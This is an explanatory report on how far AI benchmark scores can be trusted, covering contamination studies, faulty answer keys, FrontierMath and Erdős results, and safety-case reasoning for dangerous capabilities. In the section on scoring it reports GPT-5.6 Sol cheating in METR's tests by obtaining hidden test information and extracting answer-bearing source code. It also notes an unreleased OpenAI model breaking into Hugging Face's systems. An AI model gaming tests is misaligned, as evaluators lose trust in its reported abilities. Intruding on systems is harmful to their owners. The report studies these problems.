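| Benchmark and training material | Before | Practised half | Other half | Related benchmark |
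|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3% → 27.7% |
| MuSR, equivalent questions | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3% → 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1% → 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, reworded | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1% → 49.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3% → 49.2% |
| MBPP, equivalent questions | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |

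The model improved as much on MuSR questions it had not practised as on those it had. It had become better at MuSR questions in general, more through narrow optimisation than through memorising answers. A held-out set of MuSR questions would not reveal this, because the model would do just as well on those. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a control benchmark from the same field alongside the main one.

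The study's controls were weak. The one for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored only a little above guessing, so a flat score there is weak evidence about transfer. Training on questions equivalent to those in MBPP raised the score on another programming test, HumanEval, by 12 points, which looks like a real gain in programming skill.

In a last experiment, the researchers used fewer duplicates. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were equivalents of questions from one half of MuSR. Scores on the other half were 10 to 11 points higher than after fine-tuning without any equivalents. They call this amount of duplication realistic because each practised question had four duplicates, a rate they had estimated from MBPP. But they found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo 3's data, and the 500 examples made up 5% of the fine-tuning set. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 also arose because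 the model trained without equivalents got worse during fine-tuning.

### Testing whether a model recognises the questions

Researchers can also test for leaks by questioning the model, which works even when the training data is secret. Reddy M and Karmakar hid one word of an MMLU question or one of its wrong answers, and asked six models to fill it in. They flagged a question if the model got the word right or reproduced at least half of the missing answer. On average, this test flagged 72.5% of the questions, compared with 13.8% for their web search.

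The higher figure probably includes many false alarms. Reddy M and Karmakar assumed that a model that had not seen a question would almost never guess a missing word. But language models learn by predicting words, and they can often guess a missing one from context. To correct the figure, the researchers would need to run the same test on questions written after the models' training ended and subtract the rate of correct guesses there.

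DeepSeek-R1's results also look like a measurement fault. The model reproduced at least half of the hidden answer for 76.6% of the questions, yet it never reproduced a whole answer exactly and never filled in a single missing word. It answered only 29.2% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. Reddy M and Karmakar's software may have misread the model's answers, which would be a simpler explanation than the unusual kind of memory they propose.

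They also reworded 100 questions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4%, but two of the six models did better on the reworded questions. GPT-4o gained nine points, perhaps because it had written the new wording.

A model's recall of test material is much stronger evidence of a leak when nobody could have guessed the text. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model has to change the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem for up to 15 turns to get them to recall it. All three could recite details of some problems or their fixes. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the description and the fix. By comparison, Gemini 3's knowledge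 of ARC's colour code showed only that it recognised a format.

Even a perfect recitation doesn't show how much the leak raised a model's score, because the model might have solved the problem anyway. A model that recites nothing may still have learned from the question, as the MuSR results suggest.

### New questions of the same difficulty

A new test of similar difficulty can show how much leaked questions raised a score. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,000 school arithmetic problems, called GSM1k, to match an older public benchmark, GSM8K. To check that the two sets were similarly hard, they compared properties such as the number of steps in a solution and how often people got the problems right. Several model families scored noticeably lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. Because the sets were matched, the researchers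 could attribute the lower scores to overfitting to the old problems.

The most important recent comparison lacks that check. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 published flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a description of each flaw and the developers' fix. It can take up to 300 turns and gets credit for each stage it reaches, out of 16.

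In May 2026, Lee and Brumley reported that eight publicly available models almost never reached the last stage. GPT-5.5 reached it for one flaw, and only when it ran in OpenAI's own coding software. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released publicly, reached it for 18 of the 41 flaws. Less than four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company was concerned about contamination and built a new version of the evaluation from 20 more recent flaws. These flaws became public after Astra's training data cutoff, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The scores below are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

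| | Public version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 41, public by May 2026 | 20, from June to August 2026 |
| Credit | For each stage reached | Only for complete success |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5%, or 11.5% when it hit fewer limits |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

The new version is harder than the public one in at least one way, because it gives no partial credit. Astra's drop of 61 points may therefore overstate how much leaks had inflated its public score. OpenAI also warns that complete success may be impossible for some of the new flaws. If it were possible for only 10 of the 20, Astra's 39% would be 78% of the highest achievable score.

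The versions probably also score repeated attempts differently. On the public version, OpenAI combined the best results from five attempts at each flaw. On the new one, 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8, which isn't a whole number, so the score must be an average over several attempts or several targets. If Astra had a 39% chance of success on every attempt at every flaw, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on about 92% of the flaws. If it always succeeded on the same flaws and never on the others, more attempts would add nothing. The difference in scoring could therefore explain very little of the gap or most of it.

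Sol's scores give a rough idea of how much harder the new version is. Using its 11.5% score, Sol lost 67 points, more than Astra did. Its odds of earning credit fell by a factor of 28, from 3.65 to 1 on the public version to 0.13 to 1 on the new one. If the new version is harder for Astra by the same factor, Astra's odds of 0.64 to 1 on it correspond to 18 to 1 on the public version, or a score of about 95%. Using Sol's 5.5% score instead gives 98%.

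So Astra's 100% is only slightly higher than we would expect from Sol's drop, and Astra need not have benefited from leaks any more than Sol did. But leaks could still have helped both models, since Sol may also have trained on material about the public flaws, and equal help would produce the same numbers. To tell leaks apart from a difference in difficulty, OpenAI could ask human experts to attempt both versions, as Scale AI's researchers did with arithmetic.

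One task also provides direct evidence of a leak. Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI cites this as a reason the public score may be inflated. The scoring was faulty too, since the benchmark gave credit for the wrong flaw.

The evidence that Astra improved on Sol is much stronger than the evidence for Astra's exact level of ability. On flaws that neither model is likely to have trained on, Astra's odds of success were about five times Sol's, even using Sol's higher score of 11.5%. Astra also did better on tests that OpenAI or others had built privately. On SRE-Bench, which uses 19 privately written programs, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in a single attempt, compared with 55.9% for Sol. On an internal test in which all but one of the flaws were previously unknown, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets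 and Sol on one. OpenAI did not rely on the public ExploitBench score alone when it gave Astra its highest cyber rating, "Critical".

### Do private tests last longer?

If leaks were the main reason benchmarks stop being useful, private ones should last longer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 text benchmarks and found no significant difference between those with public and private test questions. But only four of the 60 were private, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

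Saturation is also poor evidence of leakage, because models that become able to do a task will saturate a private test of it too, as they did with the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games. Keeping a test private makes a high score better evidence of real ability, even if it does not delay that score.

The study's measure of saturation deserves some care. It takes the scores s₁ and s₅ of the best and fifth-best models and calculates

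S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE is the uncertainty in the difference between the two scores. S is near 1 when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart, even if they are all low. A benchmark that every model fails can therefore count as saturated.

To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated SE as if each test had only the square root of its number of questions. If the top model scores 95% and the fifth 90% on 400 questions, S is about 0.70 with this adjustment and 0.0007 without it. They found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, but only 18.3% of the 60 stayed in the same category without the adjustment. The ranking of benchmarks changed much less.

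Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Tests written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate. The study's example is ARC-AGI, but models have since saturated all three versions.

### Passes that come from the scoring

A model can also pass by exploiting a weakness in the test software, even if it lacks the ability and hasn't seen the answers beforehand. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, Sol got information about a task's hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

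Sol's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, that gap equals more than 16 months of progress. If the runs in which Sol took a shortcut count as failures, the estimate could be too low, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks without one. Leaving those runs out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. Counting them as successes would credit Sol with skills it had not used.

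METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on Sol's other benchmark scores and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve METR's report, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR notes that the prompt and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might find a different rate.

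Scoring software can also be wrong without any cheating. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used program for marking MATH gave the benchmark's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%. The developers have since fixed the program, which had been marking some correct answers wrong.

SWE-bench Verified had a similar flaw, on top of the leaks. OpenAI had engineers review 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82. Some hidden tests required the code to be written one way, so they rejected other correct solutions. Others checked for features that the problem description did not mention.

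In one case, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description. A correct fix that uses another name fails, which gives an advantage to a model that remembers the original fix. Faults like this also limit how high a model can score honestly. If all 82 faulty problems are impossible without inside knowledge, a model that solved everything else would score about 84%. The best score when OpenAI dropped the benchmark in February 2026 was 80.9%, so a much higher one would have been suspicious.

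The faulty problems also helped to expose the leaks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced a setting that the hidden tests required but the description did not. Test makers could deliberately plant a few impossible questions and examine any model that gets them right.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark that seemed to have fewer leaks, but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July. According to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), an audit had found that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken.

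## Were models that passed the hardest exams able outside them?

Fixing leaks and scoring faults makes a benchmark score easier to trust, but the model may still have practised for that kind of test. Work that had no benchmark provides stronger evidence, because developers could not have trained a model on the test questions. The most evidence of this kind comes from mathematics, where models in 2026 passed the hardest tests and also solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

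### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, that the research group Epoch AI built with more than 70 mathematicians. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* explains that Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level and Tier 4 is research mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take several days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The model can run Python code while it works, then submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. It gets one point for the right answer and does not have to prove it.

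*AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch AI as saying that some Tier 4 problems might remain unsolved by AI "for decades". By September 2026, 14 months after Tier 4 came out, models had solved every problem in its corrected version at least once.

| Date | Model or system | Tier 4 score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | about 5% | |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 |
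| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician, a system of agents | 48% | 23 of 48 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 of 41, corrected version |

The co-mathematician had no compute limit, while Epoch AI usually caps runs at a million tokens, so its score is not strictly comparable with the others. Its developers never saw the problems, because Epoch AI's staff typed them in.

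*Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models, reports that OpenAI's FrontierMath result for o3 became controversial when outsiders learned that the company had funded the benchmark and had nearly all its problems and solutions. Epoch AI and OpenAI replied that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on this material. A verbal agreement is weak reassurance, but Epoch AI had also withheld some problems, so the scores can be checked directly on those.

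OpenAI had 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI held out the other 20. If OpenAI had trained on its 28, its models should have done better on those than on the held-out ones, but they did worse. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, and five of them were held-out ones, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Google had no such access, and its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved only one problem fewer than GPT-5 Pro in the main comparison. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the held-out ones. On Tiers 1 to 3 it did better on the problems OpenAI could see, solving 52% of them and 42% of the held-out ones. Neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences was statistically significant.

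Astra's 97.6% passes the same check. Epoch AI removed seven faulty Tier 4 problems in June 2026. Even if all seven were held out, 13 held-out problems remained. Astra missed only one problem in total, so it solved at least 12 whose solutions OpenAI did not have, unless OpenAI had since obtained more of the set.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

The June correction found errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems (147 of 350), far more than Epoch AI had estimated. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven, so 38% had been faulty. It had originally estimated that about one problem in 20 contained an error. In October 2025 it allowed for an error rate of 10% when it estimated how many problems were truly out of reach in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*.

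Part of the earlier failure was therefore a measurement error, since a model that solved a problem correctly would be marked wrong if the answer key was wrong. The company blog Digital Applied (2026) reports that all scores rose after the correction.

But errors cannot explain most of the rise on Tier 4. By October 2025 models had solved nine of the 48 problems at least once, leaving 39 that no tested model had solved. At most 19 of those were faulty, so at least 20 were sound. Less than a year later, Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems in the corrected set.

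### Final answers and full proofs

A correct final numerical answer does not show that the reasoning behind it was sound. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post about OpenAI's early scores, was written by someone who had seen models do worse than those scores suggested. The writer suspected that the main reason was the benchmark's format, which allows only problems whose answers are easy to write down and check.

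Early studies of proofs supported this suspicion. In March 2025, researchers gave several reasoning models the USA Math Olympiad problems within hours of the contest, and experts graded the proofs. No model scored above 5%. But that July, an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, on six new problems that each required a proof several pages long. Scientific American noted that models had been failing spectacularly at such problems until that year.

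Olympiad problems are still exercises with known solutions. First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians, is closer to ordinary research. Its problems came from the organisers' own work, and they had solved each one but not published the proof. At least two had been open for years before the organisers solved them, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Results in the February round were mixed (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). By June, the best model got six or seven of ten new problems basically right, which Howlett gave a mediocre grade in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026).

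The marking in June was unusually thorough. Thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems, with two or three referees per submission, without knowing who had written them. They judged correctness, novelty, clarity and the accuracy of citations, and could ask for revisions, as journal referees do. This is a much better test of whether the work is usable than an automatic check of the final answer. Ten problems are too few to measure a success rate precisely, but a model that had only learned to guess final answers would have failed nearly all of them.

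### Problems that nobody had solved

An unsolved problem has no known answer that could have leaked into a model's training data. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős considered how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows. Nine mathematicians verified the result.

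One of the nine was Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems. In October 2025 he had pointed out that ten supposed OpenAI solutions were already in the published literature, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026). The unit distance problem was famous, and specialists had published many partial results on it, so the new result is good evidence that a model could find something new and important. It doesn't show how often a model could do so.

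It also gives little information about when models first became able to do this. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* repeats a report that the mathematician Xiao Ma got GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, to rediscover the result. If so, a public model had much of the ability before anyone noticed. But someone who knows that a conjecture is false can steer a model towards a counterexample, and the details of Ma's prompting were not public. OpenAI also had not disclosed how many times it rewrote its own prompts or whether it had specialised its model for the task.

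Two months later, on 19 July, Levent Alpöge presented an explicit three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and reported having found it with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, such as the one that takes (x, y) to (x + y², y). It said that such a map must have a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches space near each point, is a nonzero constant. In this example, the determinant is 1 everywhere and the inverse is (x − y², y). Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), called the counterexample extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Unlike the unit distance result, it came from a model that the public could use, but it is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone because a mathematician was directing the work.

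Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, repeat four objections Tao made to treating such results as evidence. Companies announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out the cost. Outsiders cannot tell how much mathematicians guided the model, or how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody had tried different models on the same problems.

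OpenAI's October release partly addresses the objection about failures. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts from a newer internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so about 9% led to published results. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) adds that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, which leaves less room for human guidance. The Xena Project found that about 45% of the papers came with code for Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof.

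OpenAI chose the problems, and "progress" can mean much less than a solution, so the 9% is not a success rate for open problems in general. The company also released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders can hardly judge what the model took from the literature. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Three is a small share of the 722 manuscripts, but a day is not long for finding errors.

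### The same model on a test and on open problems

Epoch AI built a benchmark that meets most of Tao's objections. It consists of 68 conjectures, which Bloom picked as the most interesting and apparently difficult Erdős problems still open in August 2026. The model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, alone, without internet access, and for no more than $300. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and that four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

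The model that scored 97.6% on Tier 4 scored 3% on open problems. Some of that gap comes from requiring proofs in Lean. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines in Lean, because the Lean version had to include a full proof of a deep earlier theorem. The budget also mattered, since Astra solved three more of the conjectures in further attempts with more money.

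| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Each success on the last three problems cost more than $300, so the official run would have stopped those attempts before they succeeded. Astra solved none of the other 63 conjectures, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The ability that Tier 4 measured does extend to problems outside it, but a model will succeed on leading open problems far less often than on Tier 4.

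The low scores on the new benchmark were also a poor guide to how long such problems would remain beyond AI's abilities. Models scored 0% and 3% in September. By 29 October, people and models had solved 17 of the 68 problems, though not under the benchmark's rules, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions were in OpenAI's release.

Ordinary mathematicians had noticed the change too. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints posted in August 2026 acknowledged AI use, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Authors may have become readier to admit using it, but that alone is unlikely to explain a sixfold rise in four months. If the rise in FrontierMath scores had come only from leaked answers or narrow practice, mathematicians would have had little reason to start using the models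 in their research.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced 2,500 short-answer and multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects, written by experts around the world. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, according to The Conversation (2026), and others cover topics such as ancient Palmyrene inscriptions and bird anatomy. The best model in early 2025 scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

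The low starting score came partly from how the organisers chose the questions. They tried each proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly, as Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that passed this filter, and reviewers then narrowed them down. Scores on an exam built this way start near zero however much the models know, because the organisers have removed the questions those models could answer.

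Scores on such an exam will then rise somewhat even if models don't improve. If a model gets a certain question right half the time, it has an even chance of failing that question when the organisers screen it, and then an even chance of getting it right in the real exam. A new model with different strengths gains more, because the organisers removed only the questions that suited the old models. Still, the best models of early 2025 scored only 8%, so luck on a second try can explain a few points at most. The rest of the rise needs another explanation, such as greater knowledge, better reasoning or leaks. Fable 5.2 also had tools, which make some questions easier.

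Worse, the filter raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer, and models get 80% of the sound ones right. The filter keeps the 190 sound questions that models miss and almost all of the 50 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to about 21%.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions that required several steps of reasoning, and found that the official answers to 16 were wrong or physically impossible. If 16% of all the exam's answers were wrong, a perfect model would score about 84%, and 74.2% would be close to that limit. But the physics sample may not be typical of the exam, and reviewers who worked forward from the physics may themselves have made mistakes.

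The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made the exam, have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in an independent test in October 2026. That score is not directly comparable to Fable 5.2's 74.2%, because the model and test conditions differ, but it makes it unlikely that the high scores on the original exam depend mainly on faulty questions.

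A high score on one hard exam does not guarantee a high score on another. In OpenAI's own comparison of leading models, Astra came last on Humanity's Last Exam, despite its near-perfect score on Tier 4. Many questions on Humanity's Last Exam depend on rare facts, which a model cannot work out by reasoning.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

Exams for experts don't test things any adult can do. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 questions that are easy for people, built from ones that some model had gotten wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when each had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

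If a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly and its errors are independent, it will get a question right five times in a row about 86% of the time. If it always failed the same 3% of questions, its score would stay at 97% however many times the researchers repeated them. The drop therefore means that many errors are scattered over questions the model usually gets right, so users can't avoid them by learning which questions not to ask.

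Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a far larger visual gap between people and models, using tasks like counting the closed loops in a tangle. It has 17 tasks with five questions each. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 10.6% of the questions right and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. Yet Alpöge found the Jacobian counterexample with Fable 5 in July 2026, the same month as the study. The study does not cover Astra or later models, and a test designed around a known weakness is weak evidence of how often that weakness matters in practice.

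### Robustness

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, thinks the open question is robustness, meaning whether models reliably handle problems unlike those in their training data. In August 2025 he wrote that the newest models still failed to generalise in this way, a problem he had identified in neural networks in 1998. He was more positive about Astra. gleem, in *On Progress Toward AGI*, quotes him as finding it "pretty impressive" and noting that several reports suggested a genuine advance. He also felt vindicated, because Astra had built some explicit symbolic models of the world while working, and he had argued for years that AI needs them.

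Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* pointed out in 2022 that newer versions of GPT had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus had replied that the chance of a right answer had gone up for any given example, but that he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. The difficulty with this position is that no list of solved examples, however long, could refute it. His claim needs a test that models could pass, and the repeated and varied questions in *Humanity's First Exam* are a reasonable one. By that measure, the best models are fairly robust on easy questions, but less so than their single-try scores suggest.

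The research results count against the stronger claim that models fail whenever they leave their training data, since nobody had written down a solution to the unit distance problem. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that a solution to an open problem may rearrange known techniques, and that experts can need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one, which is also true of human work. The results do not show that models are reliable. Astra succeeded on only one of three attempts at problems 548 and 571, which was enough because Lean rejects a faulty proof and the model can try again. A model that acts in the world often has no such check and may get only one attempt.

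### Does success depend on checkable answers?

Chollet and colleagues think reasoning models need fields where software can check the answers, which fits how developers train them with reinforcement learning. But researchers can also notice success more easily in such fields, so the pattern may partly reflect what is easy to measure.

OpenAI's olympiad team disputes part of this view. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the team says it used general methods that also suit tasks where success is hard to verify, rather than a system made for mathematics. A written proof is harder to mark than a number, but experts usually come to agree on whether it is right. They have no comparable way to settle whether a business plan or an essay is good. The olympiad result shows that models can succeed at a task that is harder to check, but not that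 they can succeed at tasks with no clear standard.

The visual tests show that checkable answers aren't enough for a model to do well. Software can easily generate tangled loops and check the count, yet models failed at the task. Models also do better in some checkable fields than in others. On Epoch AI's indices, which combine many benchmarks, Astra led in mathematics with 170 points but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Checkable answers make rapid progress possible, but developers still have to train for the skill, and the model has to be able to perceive the problem.

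Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that designers of new reasoning tests must give up at least one of four things: text-only questions, short tasks, easy marking, and the assumption that human experts do better than the models. First Proof gave up easy marking, and its organisers would have to recruit referees again for every new model.

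## How does a failed evaluation become an argument that a model is safe?

Most of the tests described so far measure skills that developers want their models to have. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into a power company's network or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Developers hope for a low score, because they can use it to argue that the model is safe to release.

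Letting a model attempt the harm itself would be too dangerous, so testers use proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that require similar abilities. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives examples. To find out whether a model could help terrorists develop a bioweapon, testers might check whether it can correctly answer more than half of a set of questions about bioweapon development. To find out whether it could earn money and spread copies of itself online, they might check whether it can open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs.

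A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does if a model has them. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) counted four companies that had published one (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic and OpenAI) and 16 that had promised to. The frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for extra safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, required stronger protection against the theft of any model that could survive and replicate on the internet.

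### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It focuses on severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Each area has two thresholds. The two for cybersecurity are below, where "hardened" means well protected.

| | High | Critical |
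|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
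| What OpenAI must do | Add security controls, and add safeguards before releasing the model or using it widely inside the company | Add safeguards during development too, and halt development until it has specified them |

A model can score above zero and still fail such an evaluation. OpenAI sets a score in advance for each automated test. If a model stays below these scores, an internal committee may conclude that the model has reached neither threshold and recommend no further action. The committee can also ask for slower checks, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous abilities. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

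OpenAI wrote in the April 2025 framework that it had until then been confident its models were safe to deploy because of their limitations. Its tests had shown that even its most advanced models, with no safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI expected this to change soon.

OpenAI was still using these definitions in September 2026, when it rated GPT-6 Astra. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had begun rewriting the framework in August, after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed a broader approach than the current framework.

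### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation already use them. Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments an AI developer could make into four kinds, and compare them to reasons to believe a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), in jail (control), or not the sort of person who steals (trustworthiness). Or the head of the security service may vouch that the diamond is secure (deference), which for AI would mean relying on the judgement of a trusted AI adviser.

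An inability argument claims that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even if its developer removed every restriction. It has five premises:

1. The testers have identified the ways in which people, or the model itself, could cause the harm.
2. A model that cannot do the proxy tasks cannot cause the harm either.
3. The testers got the model's best performance on the proxy tasks.
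4. The model failed them.
5. It will go on failing for as long as it is in use.

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work out such an argument for cyberattacks and list ways each step could fail. They treat each claim as true or false, but suggest that developers could attach probabilities. If each of the five premises had an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 77%. So a developer can be fairly sure of every step and still not very sure of the conclusion. The remaining 23% is not the chance of a catastrophe, because a model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is flawed.

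### Finding the threats

The cyber template describes each threat as a combination of an attacker, a method and a target. In its main example, a model helps someone with technical skills but no security expertise find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer must show that the model would not raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

Nobody can list every possible attack, so Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the "easiest" threats, the ones that need the least sophisticated skills. If a model can't help with those, it probably can't help with anything more advanced. This shortcut is sensible, but it doesn't cover attacks unlike any seen before. For those, the template relies on monitoring after release and on the developer's willingness to withdraw the model. But harm could occur before anyone notices it, and the developer has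 strong commercial reasons not to withdraw the model.

Benchmark designers have often been wrong about what a task requires, as they were with Winograd schemas and the ARC puzzles. A safety tester who makes the same mistake might assume that an attack needs a skill the model lacks, and so leave out a threat the model could carry out by other means. Records of models passing tests in unexpected ways therefore weaken the first premise, even if the tests had nothing to do with safety.

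### Choosing proxy tasks

For the proxy tasks, the template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a target system. Software can mark them easily, because the model either finds the string or doesn't. To set the pass mark, testers need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises with only internet search. Even a careful experiment may get this wrong, because volunteers don't have a real attacker's motives or constraints. Goemans and colleagues also warn that evaluators may be tempted to pick tasks the model does badly on, because the company wants to release the model.

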